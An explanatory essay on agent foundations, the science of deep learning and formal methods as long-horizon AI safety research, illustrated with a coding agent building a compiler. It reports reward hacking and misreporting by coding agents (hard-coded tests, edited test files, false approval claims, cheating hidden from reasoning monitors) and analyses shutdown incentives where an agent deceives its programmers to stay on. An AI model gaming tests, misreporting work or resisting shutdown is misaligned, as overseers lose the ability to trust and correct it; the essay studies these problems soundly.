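# Agent foundations, the science of deep learning and formal methods as long-horizon bets in AI safety

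## What are the three programmes, and why are they called long-horizon bets?

Agent foundations, the science of deep learning and formal methods are research programmes in AI safety, the field that tries to keep AI systems from doing serious harm. Researchers in agent foundations want a mathematical theory of agents, which are systems that choose actions based on how well they expect those actions to achieve a goal. Researchers in the science of deep learning look for laws that predict what a neural network will learn and how it will behave afterwards. Researchers in formal methods write computer-checkable proofs that a system meets a stated requirement. All of these researchers hope to know how an AI system will behave before anyone tries it. As of late 2026, none of them can do that for a leading model, and nobody can say with much confidence whether or when they will.

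### How a network learns

A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers in it, the weights. Text or pixels go in as numbers, the weights determine what happens to them, and an answer comes out. Nobody sets the weights by hand. Developers start from random values, run the network on examples and compute the loss, a number that measures how far the outputs are from the desired ones. Calculus then gives the gradient, which is how much the loss would change with a small change to each weight. A training program moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss, then does it again, a very large number of times. This is gradient descent, and the rule fits on one line:

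new weights = old weights − (learning rate × gradient of the loss)

Suppose a toy network has a single weight w and a loss of (w − 3)². At w = 5, the loss and the gradient are both 4. With a learning rate of 0.1, one training step moves the weight to 4.6 and the loss falls to 2.56. Training a large language model adjusts billions of weights at once in the same way.

Anyone training a network can record every weight, gradient and loss value, as Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) point out in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*. They argue that training is hard to understand because the data, the network's design and the update rule interact in complex ways that mathematicians cannot yet follow.

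Developers train chatbots and coding agents in stages. The network first learns to predict human text. It then attempts tasks, and developers score the attempts and adjust the network's weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. This method is called reinforcement learning.

A low loss shows that a network fits its training examples. It is much weaker evidence about generalisation, which is how the network behaves on inputs it did not meet in training. Many settings of the weights fit the same examples but produce different outputs on other inputs, and developers have only indirect influence over which setting they get. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes a medical case from 2018. Networks trained to find pneumonia in chest scans turned out to be recognising scans from hospitals with a lot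 of pneumonia, and they did much worse on scans from unfamiliar hospitals. The training itself had not failed, since the hospital did help predict pneumonia in the training data.

*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a primer from the Washington think tank CSIS, calls a system misaligned when its behaviour diverges from what its developers or users intended. This broad definition covers both the pneumonia networks and the chatbot that misreads a question. Safety researchers worry more about strategic cases, where a model exploits a loophole, hides information or breaks an instruction to advance some objective. CSIS adds that no study has shown a deployed frontier model to have a lasting objective incompatible with human control. The worst behaviour has mostly appeared in staged experiments.

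### A coding agent that might cheat

The rest of this discussion uses one example. A user asks a coding agent for a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions a machine can run, and provides a written description and a few dozen automated tests. The agent works for hours, produces more code than the user will ever read, and reports that every test passes. That report leaves open whether the agent has actually written a compiler.

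An agent can sometimes pass the tests it sees without writing a program that works in real use. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) gave agents 30 programming tasks in *SpecBench*, from a small file parser to an operating system kernel. The agents could see one set of tests, which checked each feature separately. A second, hidden set combined the same features as a real user would, without adding requirements. Nearly every agent scored close to perfect on the visible tests, but scores on the hidden ones varied widely. One agent's "compiler" was a 2,900-line lookup table of memorised test inputs.

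This is usually called reward hacking, which means scoring well on a measure in a way its designers did not intend. Zhao and colleagues found that it got worse as tasks got larger. The largest gap between visible and hidden scores was 21 percentage points on tasks whose reference solution was under 10,000 lines, and 100 points on those above 25,000 lines. Their measure probably overcounts hacking because it includes the whole gap, and some of that must be ordinary bad engineering, where features work alone but break in combination. Weaker models had larger gaps, which fits that explanation.

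Other evidence of cheating is harder to explain away. For *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) built an environment where agents could easily hard-code the answers or edit the test files, and saw explicit reward hacking from both OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. Hidden tests did little to help catch it, but a second language model judging the work did well on the clear cases. Transluce's *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* covers 8,600 real coding sessions. Agents seriously misrepresented their success in about 2% of them and seriously evaded monitoring in about 2%, for instance by claiming an approval that no reviewer had given.

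Asking a model not to cheat does not reliably reduce cheating. Rogero reprints a 2025 experiment by METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, on a task where the model cheated in 80% of runs. It still cheated in 80% of runs when the prompt added "Please do not cheat", and in 95% when the prompt asked it to use only methods the task's designer likely intended.

### What developers do about it now

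Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general models, put most of their safety effort into making current models and their next successors safer. This near-term work has several layers, which at OpenAI include safety training, behavioural testing, code review by agents and monitoring of models' written reasoning, according to the company. In response to its models' break-ins during cybersecurity tests in 2026, Anthropic renewed its efforts to fix or remove training tasks that reward bad behaviour and expanded its alignment training. Evaluations are deliberate searches for problems. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR assess the misalignment risk from agents working inside their companies. For monitoring, OpenAI has one of its models review the finished sessions of its internal coding agents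 and pass suspicious ones to people, according to IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026). Applied interpretability means inspecting a network's internal activity for practical ends. Anthropic used it to analyse reckless or destructive actions that Claude Mythos 5 took in tests, and reported that the model was aware they were transgressive.

All of this work is useful, but it finds faults one at a time. Anthropic calls the field "unsettled science". Repairs can backfire. Rogero cites work in which developers trained a model against the cheating they saw in its written reasoning, and the model learned to cheat without writing it down. It also isn't obvious how to interpret a clean result. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reviewed Anthropic's safety report on its November models and complained that he could not tell which test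 scores would have changed the company's assessment of the risk of biological or cyber attacks. A theory linking test scores to behaviour outside the test would address that complaint, but none exists.

### Three questions about the same agent

Suppose the agent has passed its visible tests. It may have been trying to write a compiler or trying to pass tests. As long as the tests are good, both aims lead to the same code. Engineers have no agreed way to inspect the system and tell which aim it had, or even a precise statement of what "trying" means for a network. Agent foundations seeks definitions of such terms, and theorems about whatever satisfies those definitions. Alex Altair, an independent researcher, describes the subject in *My research agenda in agent foundations* (2023) as the "(thus far lack of) formal foundations" for understanding powerful AI.

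Two of Altair's open problems apply directly to the compiler. The first is how to tell whether a trained system contains an optimiser, a process that steers the world towards a narrow set of outcomes. The second is whether some powerful optimisers are inherently limited in reach. An agent of that kind would work hard on the compiler but never on the tests that grade it. This limit matters because the agent and its tests are on the same computer, a small instance of embedded agency, in which an agent is part of the world it reasons about.

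The agent foundations community is small. Iliad's *Announcing: Agent Foundations 2026 at CMU* invited applications for a five-day meeting of about 35 people at Carnegie Mellon University in March 2026. Conitzer, who is also at Carnegie Mellon, asks in *Conceptual Research on AI Safety* whether agency is a good abstraction for thinking about AI at all.

A scientist of deep learning would want to know how the agent came to cheat. Presumably it could game the tests in some of its training tasks, and doing so earned reward. The scientist would ask how many such tasks it takes before the cheating spreads to other work, and whether a more capable model needs more or fewer of them. It isn't clear from current evidence even whether more capable models cheat more. Rogero compares the *SpecBench* result, where they cheated less, with two reports of the opposite for most model families. The programme's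 goal is a predictive law, a formula relating things a developer can measure, such as the make-up of the training data, to what the model does later. To be of much use, the law would have to hold for models trained after it was written down.

Simon and thirteen colleagues at American universities and institutes propose calling a theory of this type learning mechanics, by analogy with physics. They include rigorous foundations for safety work among its aims. Another effort is Principia, a London research agenda on generalisation under the neuroscientist Andrew Saxe, according to a notice on Matt Dellago's LessWrong page. Others work on singular learning theory, which relates what a model learns to the geometry of its loss near good solutions.

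An engineer using formal methods would work on the compiler itself, starting with a specification, which is a precise statement of what the program must do. Here the specification might be that, for every valid source program, the compiled version behaves as the language's definition requires. The engineer or the agent then has to supply a proof that the code meets the specification, and a small trusted program checks each step. A lookup table with a few dozen entries cannot pass, because the specification covers infinitely many source programs. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a government funder, has backed work in this area through a programme led by David Dalrymple, and the developers of proof checkers such as Lean supply the tools.

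A checked proof would settle whether this compiler is sound, but not why the agent had been inclined to fake one, or what the same agent will do later on a task for which nobody can write the specification. Proving things about the network is far harder than proving things about the code it writes. Agent foundations also deals in theorems, but Altair disclaims any aim of provably safe AI and uses proofs to understand how agents in general behave.

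### What makes them bets

A long-horizon bet is research that has a modest chance of success and an uncertain, possibly distant payoff, but would matter greatly if it worked. Its value depends partly on whether anyone will need the result. In *Returning to ARC*, Paul Christiano, who leads the Alignment Research Center (ARC), estimates a 20–30% chance that existing methods for alignment and control break down before AI is broadly superhuman. If that chance is 25%, and a theory project independently has a 5% chance of succeeding in time, the project has about a 1 in 80 chance of making the difference. Those odds are poor for most purposes but may be perfectly good for insurance against losing control of AI, depending on the cost.

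*One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026) presents ARC's research as a theoretical backup plan in case today's methods fail completely. Others doubt that anyone will need the backup. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* quotes Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who left an AI safety job because he thought current strategies would be enough and saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work. In January 2026, Dalrymple, who directs the British programme, cut his estimate of the chance of human extinction from AI from 40–50% to 5–8%, even assuming no further progress on alignment.

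The three programmes differ considerably in how soon they could be useful. Engineers already prove some ordinary software correct, including compilers, so formal methods can help verify the code that AI agents write well before they can do much to verify the agents themselves. The science of deep learning has produced a few practical results. Simon and colleagues mention rules for dividing a computing budget and for carrying training settings over from small models to large ones, but concede that theory plays little role in day-to-day practice. Agent foundations is probably the furthest from use. Altair expected even incremental results to take years, and hoped for a substantial body of them after six years, "even if they turn out to be negative".

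The boundaries between these programmes are loose. ARC plans to estimate how often a model will cause a catastrophe by working from the model's internals. For the coding agent, the estimate might be of how often it would tamper with its tests. If the true rate were one in a million, a thousand trial runs would almost certainly show no tampering. The work needs a mathematical account of explanation, which is close to agent foundations, and an understanding of how real networks compute, but it aims for a good estimate rather than the proof that formal methods would require. The *Theory* pages of Arb Research's survey of AI safety work list another hybrid, called "asymptotic guarantees". These are proofs that a training process would meet a specification if it had enough data, time and network capacity.

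The same people also increasingly meet and publish together. Iliad planned a conference for 150 to 200 people in Berkeley in August 2026, covering both singular learning theory and agent foundations. The senior editorial board of the new Alignment Journal includes Saxe alongside Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematics of agents, and Dan Murfet, who works on singular learning theory.

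## What would a theory of agents have to explain?

Economists and AI researchers already have a standard theory of agents. The agent has a list of possible actions, a probability for each outcome that might follow an action, and a utility function, which gives every outcome a number for how much the agent values it. The agent works out the expected utility of each action and takes the action with the highest:

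expected utility of an action = sum over outcomes of (probability of the outcome, given the action × utility of the outcome)

Suppose a working compiler is worth 10 to the coding agent and a broken one is worth nothing. Code submitted now has a 60% chance of working, so submitting is worth 6. Another hour of debugging raises the chance to 90% but reduces the payoff by 1, so debugging first is worth 8, and the agent debugs.

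Marcus Hutter's AIXI extends this picture to an agent that doesn't initially know how its environment works. AIXI considers every computer program that might be producing its observations and rewards. A program ℓ bits long has a starting weight of 2^−ℓ, so each extra bit halves the weight. AIXI drops any program that conflicts with what it has observed, then takes the action with the highest expected total reward across the programs that remain. Under some assumptions, AIXI provably does reasonably well in any environment that a computer could simulate, though no computer could run AIXI itself.

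In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) contrast two characters, Alexei and Emmy. Alexei, whom they compare to AIXI, is playing a video game. He sees the game only through the screen, acts on it only through the controller, and can hold every possible version of it in his head. Nothing in the game can affect his brain. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to change. She has no clean boundary with fixed inputs and outputs, and she is too small to store a full model of her surroundings. She can think about herself and alter herself, because she is made of the same stuff as everything else. The coding agent is much more like Emmy, since it shares a computer with its own tests and a second copy of the same model may be reviewing its code.

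Demski and Garrabrant object that AIXI succeeds by being far bigger than its world. They don't mind that it is impossible to run, since theorists often learn from impossible ideals. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) gives the example of an environment that contains a second AIXI. Such an environment is not computable, so it is missing from the list of programs that the first AIXI considers. *The World Is Bigger!* (2025) instead defines an agent as a computation that the environment carries out.

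Demski and Garrabrant sort the resulting difficulties into four problems: decision theory, embedded world-models, robust delegation and subsystem alignment. The list largely reorganises an earlier MIRI agenda by Soares and Fallenstein, *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*.

### Decision theory: the five and the ten

An agent can take a $5 note or a $10 note, and cares only about money. It knows its own source code and the code of the world, which gives the agent whichever note it takes. Before choosing, it looks for a proof of what each choice would earn. If it finds a proof that taking the $5 earns more, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10.

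With enough time to search, this agent takes the $5 because of the sentence P: "If the agent takes the $5, it gets $5, and if it takes the $10, it gets nothing."

1. Suppose P has a proof. The agent will eventually find it and take the $5.
2. P is then true. The agent does get $5, and the half about the $10 holds because logicians count any "if A, then B" as true when A is false.
3. So if P is provable, P is true. The agent can prove this much by studying its own code.
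4. By Löb's theorem, a result in logic from 1955, any proof system that can prove "if P is provable, then P is true" can also prove P. So P has a proof, and the agent takes the $5.

Demski and Garrabrant admit to cheating slightly by making the $10 the default. An agent that acts on the shortest proof it can find gets this easy case right, but when the world is harder to predict, the shortest proof may be a bogus one. Making the agent try random actions now and then and learn from the results isn't enough either. For example, a security guard whose employer can read the guard's source code might go unpunished for an unpredictable one-off theft but would lose the job for a settled policy of stealing, so the results of a random theft are a poor guide to the results of the policy.

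People take the $10 without difficulty, and a language model presumably would too. But nobody can write down, in general terms, what an agent is doing when it considers an action it knows it won't take.

### Embedded world-models: a map that changes the road

Alexei can learn by starting with every possible game as a hypothesis and ruling out those that don't match the screen. The usual guarantees for this kind of learning require the true world to be among the starting hypotheses, but Emmy is too small to hold even one complete hypothesis about her world. When the true world is not among the hypotheses, AIXI still predicts nearly as well as any computable predictor, but the known guarantees for its actions no longer apply.

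Even with plenty of memory, an agent cannot form an accurate model of an environment that sees the model and acts to prove it wrong. Two rock-paper-scissors players face a similar problem if each tries to predict the other by simulating the other's thinking, because each simulation contains another simulation and neither ever finishes. Game theorists solve this by having both players choose at random, with a one-in-three chance for each move, but that doesn't explain how the players could have learned this strategy.

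An agent can also be unsure of things that follow from what it already knows. The coding agent has the compiler's full source code and may still not know whether the compiler will crash on a particular input. This cannot happen in standard probability theory, where a rational agent knows every consequence of its beliefs. An agent could instead start with rough probabilities for mathematical statements and update them as proofs come in, but Demski and Garrabrant report that such beliefs can swing wildly forever. Logical induction, which Garrabrant and four colleagues published in 2016, was an early attempt to do better.

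### Robust delegation: the Löbian obstacle

Agents often need help from something more capable than they are, such as when a person builds an AI system or an AI system builds its own replacement. Demski and Garrabrant treat an agent that learns and changes over time as a case of the same problem, since its future self is also a successor it has to rely on.

One difficulty is telling the successor what to do. If the coding agent ranks its plans by the test results it predicts, a plan to edit the tests will rank highly. Daniel Dewey proposed in 2011 that an agent should instead judge the predicted results of each plan by its current standard. A plan to rig the tests scores badly by that standard, so the agent has no reason to choose it. But someone still has to supply a standard that a lookup table can't meet.

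Trust between agents is harder to explain. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) studies agents that approve the construction of very similar agents, which in turn approve others, like a repeating pattern of tiles. Suppose an agent A acts only when it can prove, in some proof system T, that the action is safe. A is deciding whether to build B, a faster agent that follows the same rule and uses the same T. It seems that A should have no objection.

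1. A has to prove in T that building B is safe, so it has to prove that whatever B later does will be safe.
2. A cannot check B's actions one by one in advance. If it could, it would hardly need B. It knows only B's rule, which is that B takes an action when it has found a proof in T that the action is safe.
3. A therefore has to get from "T proves that this action is safe" to "this action is safe", for any action B might choose.
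4. That means proving, inside T, that T can be trusted on questions of safety.
5. By Löb's theorem, T can prove "if T proves this action safe, then it is safe" only for actions that T already proves safe. If T could prove it for every action, T would prove every action safe, including wiping the disk.

The theorem has a short proof from Kurt Gödel's result that no consistent system of ordinary strength can prove its own consistency. Suppose T proves "if P is provable, then P is true". Adding the assumption that P is false gives an enlarged system, which can prove that T has no proof of P. But if T has no proof of P, then adding "P is false" to T creates no contradiction, so the enlarged system proves its own consistency. By Gödel's result, it must be inconsistent. Since T contradicts the assumption that P is false, T proves P.

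A could give B a weaker proof system that T can prove sound. B would then have to give its own successor an even weaker one, so the proof systems would weaken with each generation while the machines are supposed to become more capable. Dropping the demand for proof also causes problems. Demski and Garrabrant describe agents that trust their future selves without good reason and put a task off forever because they can always do it later.

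This obstacle may not matter much outside logic. Frontier models don't require a proof before they act. Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that the obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities, and *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketches positive results for agents that maximise expected utility. The practical question remains, though, because a developer who lets one model help train the next also has to trust a system whose individual decisions nobody can check in advance.

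### Robust delegation: the off switch

People who delegate to a machine will want to be able to stop it. In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) call an agent corrigible if it cooperates when its creators try to correct it or shut it down. Most goals give an agent a reason not to cooperate, because it can usually achieve more of its goal by staying on.

"Corrigibility" uses a model with three steps: the agent acts, the programmers either press a shutdown button or don't, and the agent acts again. If they press the button, the agent should shut down. It should neither prevent the press nor cause it, and any new agents it builds should obey the button too. Otherwise, it should do its job.

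Suppose the agent gets 10 units of utility from the job if nobody presses the button, and the programmers have a 50% chance of pressing it. The designers choose how much utility the agent gets for shutting down on command. The agent can leave the programmers alone, falsely reassure them, which cuts the chance of a press to 10%, or alarm them, which raises it to 90%. Reassuring or alarming them takes effort that lowers the job's utility to 9 but doesn't change the utility of shutting down.

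| Utility of shutting down on command | Leave them alone | Reassure them falsely | Alarm them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | **8.1** | 0.9 |
| 10 | **10** | 9.1 | 9.9 |
| 20 | 15 | 10.1 | **18.9** |

In the top row, for instance, false reassurance is worth 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 0 = 8.1. The agent deceives its programmers to stay on if shutting down is worth too little, and frightens them into switching it off if shutting down is worth too much. A capable agent might do something seriously harmful to get itself switched off.

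Giving shutdown a value of 10 works only while the job is also worth 10. If luck raises the job's value to 1,000, the agent again has a reason to protect itself. Armstrong's answer was utility indifference, in which the value of shutting down adjusts to match whatever the agent would have expected had nobody pressed the button. Soares and colleagues analysed a version in which the agent ends up ranking its actions by the expected value of the job *given that nobody presses the button*. They found two serious faults in this.

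One involves a coin toss. The job is worth 10 if the coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, so just watching the coin is worth 5. But the agent could build a mechanical arm that presses the shutdown button whenever the coin lands tails. With the arm in place, if the button has not been pressed, the coin must have landed heads, so the agent values this plan at 10 and builds the arm. More generally, an agent of this kind has a reason to arrange its own shutdown whenever the news is bad, as if that could prevent the bad news.

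The other fault concerns what the agent builds. Suppose it is writing software to control heavy machinery. If the machinery stops on command, the job is worth 99. If the machinery ignores the shutdown button, the job is worth 100, but pressing the button would leave the machinery running and cause 1,000 units of damage. The agent picks the dangerous software because its reward for shutting down rises to cancel the damage, however large, so it compares only 100 with 99.

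Soares and colleagues also doubt that penalties for deception would help, because the agent would still have a reason to look for tricks that the penalty doesn't cover. They compare this to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element. They had no solution in 2015 and thought one might require giving up utility maximisation. Goldstein (2024), in *Shutdown seeking AI*, instead defends making shutdown the system's goal, and argues that this can avoid the incentive to manipulate people into pressing the button.

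### Subsystem alignment: when testing isn't enough

Developers find a capable network by searching through possible settings of its weights, and the network they find may itself search for ways to achieve a goal. Demski and Garrabrant call such a product a mesa-optimiser. Their example is evolution, which selected for reproduction but produced people, who want many other things and sometimes use contraception. A mesa-optimiser that understood its situation might do well in training only so that developers would keep it, and behave differently afterwards.

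A toy problem shows why testing is weak protection. A program is safe if it prints only 1s, and a single 0 is a catastrophe. Nobody can read the code, so the only test is to run the program and watch. Of all the programs of a given length that eventually print a 0, one takes the longest to do so. To be certain that an unknown program of that length is safe, a tester has to watch for longer than that. As the length increases, this time grows faster than any function a computer can calculate.

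The toy problem is a worst case over every program that anyone could write, and it rules out certainty from testing alone. But gradient descent doesn't pick programs at random, and researchers can see at least some of what goes on inside a network, so we can infer very little from the toy problem about how likely a trained model is to be hiding anything.

### Why would any of this matter for real systems?

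Demski and Garrabrant think the puzzles show that researchers have the wrong basic concepts of choice, belief and trust, and that it would be dangerous to build powerful optimisers while relying on those concepts. They are not predicting that a future AI system will take the $5 or fail because it is bad at counterfactuals. They also expect the picture of an agent outside its world to become more misleading as systems get smarter. They acknowledge that the paper doesn't argue at length that safety depends on fixing these problems, and they present the work mainly as an intellectual puzzle.

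Altair offers a more practical reason in *My research agenda in agent foundations*. Engineers normally learn by building things and seeing how they fail, but with a sufficiently powerful AI there may be only one chance to get it right. Altair hopes for something like the theory of computation, which settled what computers can and cannot do. In a later essay, *Agent foundations* (2025), Altair concedes that researchers are still working out which mathematical objects to study. Wyeth (2026) writes in *We are confused about agency* that people often repeat the title phrase as an argument for delaying AI until the mathematics is ready. Wyeth, who is deeply involved in this research, isn't sure the phrase is true.

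Critics outside the field make a more basic objection, that AI systems needn't resemble these agents at all. Drexler (2019) points out in *Reframing Superintelligence* that the rational agent with a utility function began as an idealised model of human decision makers, and suggests thinking of general intelligence as a collection of AI services instead. A forum post, *Future foundation models are unlikely to cleanly conform to the agent archetype*, argues similarly about large general-purpose models, because a system can be good at thinking without wanting much. *Is the ‘Agent’ Paradigm a Limiting Framework for Next-Generation Intelligent Systems?* (2025) reserves full agency for fully autonomous systems that produce themselves, which so far means living things.

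The complaint is strongest against the shutdown results, which are theorems about agents that maximise expected utility. Nobody has shown that a language model does that, even roughly. The complaint is much weaker against embedded agency, which starts from the failure of the idealised agent. The coding agent works towards a result for hours on a machine where it may be able to edit its own tests, and it would still do so if a stricter definition of "agent" excluded it.

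Proponents also suspect that training pushes systems towards agency, because a system that has to succeed in many different situations will need to work out which one it is in and choose accordingly. That is plausible, but Altair lists it as still to be proved. With a proof, developers would know when to expect a trained network to behave like the agents in the theory, but they might still not know how to build a safe one. Evolution produced human brains without any theory of agency, as Demski and Garrabrant note, and developers could build very capable AI in much the same way.

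## What has agent foundations proved so far?

Researchers in agent foundations have proved a fair amount about idealised reasoners but much less about trained systems. Logical induction and infra-Bayesianism describe how an agent could reason well despite being smaller than its world. A theorem from Google DeepMind concerns what a capable agent must have learned about its surroundings. The theory of natural latents gives conditions under which two agents must share a concept.

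### Logical induction: betting on mathematics

Logical induction lets an agent put probabilities on facts it could in principle work out, which standard probability theory doesn't allow. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) points out that a perfectly consistent reasoner would have to be as sure of the 87,653rd digit of pi as of 1 + 1 = 2.

Garrabrant and colleagues treat beliefs as prices. Each mathematical statement has a share that pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. A reasoner who gives a statement a 30% probability must buy and sell its shares at 30 cents. Each day a slow theorem prover publishes a few more theorems, the reasoner posts new prices, and traders place orders. A trader is a program that reads the prices so far and decides what to buy and sell. It must also be efficient, meaning that its computing time on day n grows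 no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n² or n³.

Suppose the reasoner prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents forever. A trader buys one share a day. Once the prover publishes the theorem, every share is worth $1, so the trader makes 50 cents a day without end, having risked only what it spent before the proof appeared. In general, a trader exploits the prices if its possible losses never pass some fixed limit while its possible gains have no limit. ("Possible" covers every combination of true and false that the published theorems haven't yet ruled out.) The logical induction criterion is then:

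no efficient trader exploits the prices

The main theorem is that, for any such theorem prover, some computer program produces prices that meet the criterion. The program works through a list of all efficient traders, caps what each can lose, and pools them into one fund, with smaller stakes for traders further down the list. Each day it searches for prices at which the fund can gain almost nothing, whatever turns out to be true. No trader can exploit these prices, because the fund would then exploit them too, and the program chose the prices to prevent that.

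Statements about the prices themselves, such as "the price of this statement is below 50 cents", pose a problem. At 40 cents this statement is true, so traders should buy, but at 60 cents it is false, so they should sell. If a trader switched abruptly from buying to selling at 50 cents, no price would be stable. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore require each trader's orders to change smoothly with the price, which guarantees a price in between where the trader neither buys nor sells.

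Many good properties follow from the criterion, usually because some trader could get rich if the property failed. For instance, prices settle down because if a price kept swinging between 40 and 60 cents, a trader could keep buying low and selling high. Earlier schemes for updating on proofs could produce probabilities that kept swinging this way.

Suppose the reasoner prices a series of statements of the form "the digit of pi at this position is a 7", for positions so remote that nobody could compute the digit in the time available. If no efficient method predicts these digits better than chance, which is plausible but unproved, the price of each new statement approaches 10 cents. If the prices stayed around 15 cents, a trader could sell one share of each statement and make about 5 cents per share on average. When the prover finally settles a digit, the price of that statement goes to $1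 if it is true and to zero if it is false.

This algorithm is impractical for serious problems because it finds patterns by trying every possible efficient trader. There is also no way to calculate how long to wait for a good answer. Suppose that for any provable statement and any price below $1, such as 99 cents, you could compute a day after which the statement's price would stay above that level. The price of an unprovable statement always settles somewhere below $1, so you could detect unprovable statements by waiting for a price to be below one of these levels after the computed day. That would give a general method for deciding what is provable, which logicians know to be impossible.

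The algorithm also can't direct its computation toward a question that matters, such as whether a particular compiler will crash. It doesn't solve the $5 and $10 puzzle either, because the probability it assigns to a false statement goes to zero, and Garrabrant and colleagues have no guarantee that its beliefs about what would follow from that statement are sensible.

MIRI's researchers say logical inductors "are not intended for practical use", but hope they will have the kind of influence that Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction has had. Solomonoff's ideal predictor is uncomputable, but its basic recipe of consulting many experts and rewarding the accurate ones is common in machine learning. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter account of the work, calls it a "partial solution". Outside MIRI, *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable*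 (2024) calls it the "crown jewel" of research on uncertainty about logic. That seems fair, because people had been listing the properties of good mathematical guesswork since the 1950s, and a single criterion yields a large share of them.

### Infra-Bayesianism: planning for the worst case

Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel designed infra-Bayesianism for agents whose hypotheses may leave out the true world. An ordinary Bayesian hypothesis gives a probability to everything the agent might observe. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis is a set of probability distributions, so it can specify some things precisely and leave the rest open. The coding agent could have a precise hypothesis about its compiler and none about the other programs on the machine.

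The agent judges each plan by the worst distribution in the set:

value of a plan = lowest expected utility of the plan under any distribution in the set

Suppose the coding agent has time to fix either the parser, which reads the source program, or the code generator, which writes the machine instructions. The user will then test one of them. Fixing the part the user tests is worth 10, and fixing the other is worth nothing. The agent knows only that the chance that the user will test the parser is between 30% and 80%.

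| Plan | Value if the chance is 30% | Value if the chance is 80% | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fix the parser | 3 | 8 | 3 |
| Fix the code generator | 7 | 2 | 2 |
| Toss a fair coin to decide | 5 | 5 | **5** |

The agent tosses the coin. An agent with a single probability would never gain by tossing it. If it settled on 55%, for example, it would fix the parser and expect 5.5, but it would get only 3 on average if the true chance were 30%. The coin guarantees an average of 5 for any chance in the range, provided the user can't see the toss before choosing the test.

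This guarantee still depends on the range being right. Widening the range protects the agent, but also makes it more cautious, so it passes up good plans because of possibilities that may be very remote. Infra-Bayesianism therefore weakens the requirement that the agent's hypotheses include the truth, but doesn't remove it.

The framework is appealing largely because it might cover many problems. MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) mentions decision theory, embedded agency and reasoning that mixes observation with logic. Progress since then has been mostly in learning theory. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025) studies a learner that repeatedly acts and observes what happens. The learner's regret is the difference between the most reward it could have received and the reward it did receive.

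The paper adapts an existing measure of difficulty, the decision-estimation coefficient, to hypotheses of this looser kind. Suppose the learner has a current best guess about the world and picks a probability for each of its actions. An adversary then looks for a hypothesis that predicts almost the same observations as the best guess but under which those actions would do badly. The coefficient is the regret that remains when both sides play as well as they can. A high value means that the learner can be badly wrong without noticing. If the value is low, any costly mistake shows up in the data, and the learner can correct it.

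The paper's "fuzzy" version requires closeness only on average. A hypothesis twice as far from the best guess as the limit allows can still count at half weight, which gives useful bounds for hypotheses that are only similar to the best guess. These theorems are about learning problems in general, and nobody has used them to derive a guarantee for a language model.

### What a capable agent must have learned

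People have argued for decades about whether an intelligent system needs a world model. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that any agent that can handle a wide enough range of long tasks must have one. For such agents, this rules out the roboticist Rodney Brooks's 1991 proposal that the world is its own best model and that a system could behave intelligently just by reacting to what it senses.

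The environment has a finite number of states. When the agent takes an action in one state, each possible next state has a fixed probability, and these probabilities make up the world model that the agent may or may not have learned. The agent always sees the whole state, can get from any state to any other, and never acts at random. Each goal it receives is a sequence of up to n steps to complete in order, or a choice between such sequences. The agent's failure rate is δ (delta) if its chance of achieving each goal is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. For example, an agent with δ = 0.1 is at least 90% as likely to achieve each goal as a perfect agent.

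The theorem is that anyone who can observe the agent's choices can work out each probability p in the environment to within

error ≤ √( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

Some values show how the bound behaves.

| True probability p | Longest goal n | Failure rate δ | Largest possible error, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 11 | 10% | 24 |
| 50% | 201 | 10% | 5.3 |
| 50% | 201 | 90% | 16 |
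| 0.1% | 201 | 10% | 0.33 |

Longer goals require a better model, even from an agent that usually fails. The error in the last row is only 0.33 points, but that is more than three times the probability itself. A very capable agent could therefore be quite wrong about rare events, which may be the ones a safety engineer cares about most.

The proof gives a procedure for extracting the model without looking at the agent's weights. Suppose an unreliable test passes 30% of the time, and the agent will run it 100 times. A researcher gives the agent the goal of committing at the start to either "at most r passes" or "more than r passes", and then being right. A competent agent commits to "more than r" when r is 10 and to "at most r" when r is 60. The researcher raises r step by step until the agent switches. A perfect agent switches at around 30, so the researcher can infer that the test's pass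 rate is about 30%. A less than perfect agent may switch a little early or late, which is why the error grows with δ.

The result does not extend to agents that care only about the next step. Richens and colleagues construct one that is optimal for every immediate goal whatever the environment's transition probabilities are, so no one can infer those probabilities from its choices.

The researchers also trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. At every goal length, the agents failed completely on some goals, so they didn't satisfy the theorem's assumption. The recipe still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, which shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√n as agents mastered longer goals. This is encouraging, although the environment was tiny.

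The objection that the assumption already contains most of the conclusion has some merit, since an agent that bets well on frequencies obviously has information about them. But the proof requires competence on only n fairly simple goals, and the theorem is a real improvement on the "good regulator" theorem of 1970, which people often cite for the same conclusion. Richens and colleagues point out that under the older theorem, an agent would count as having a model even if it took the same action in every state.

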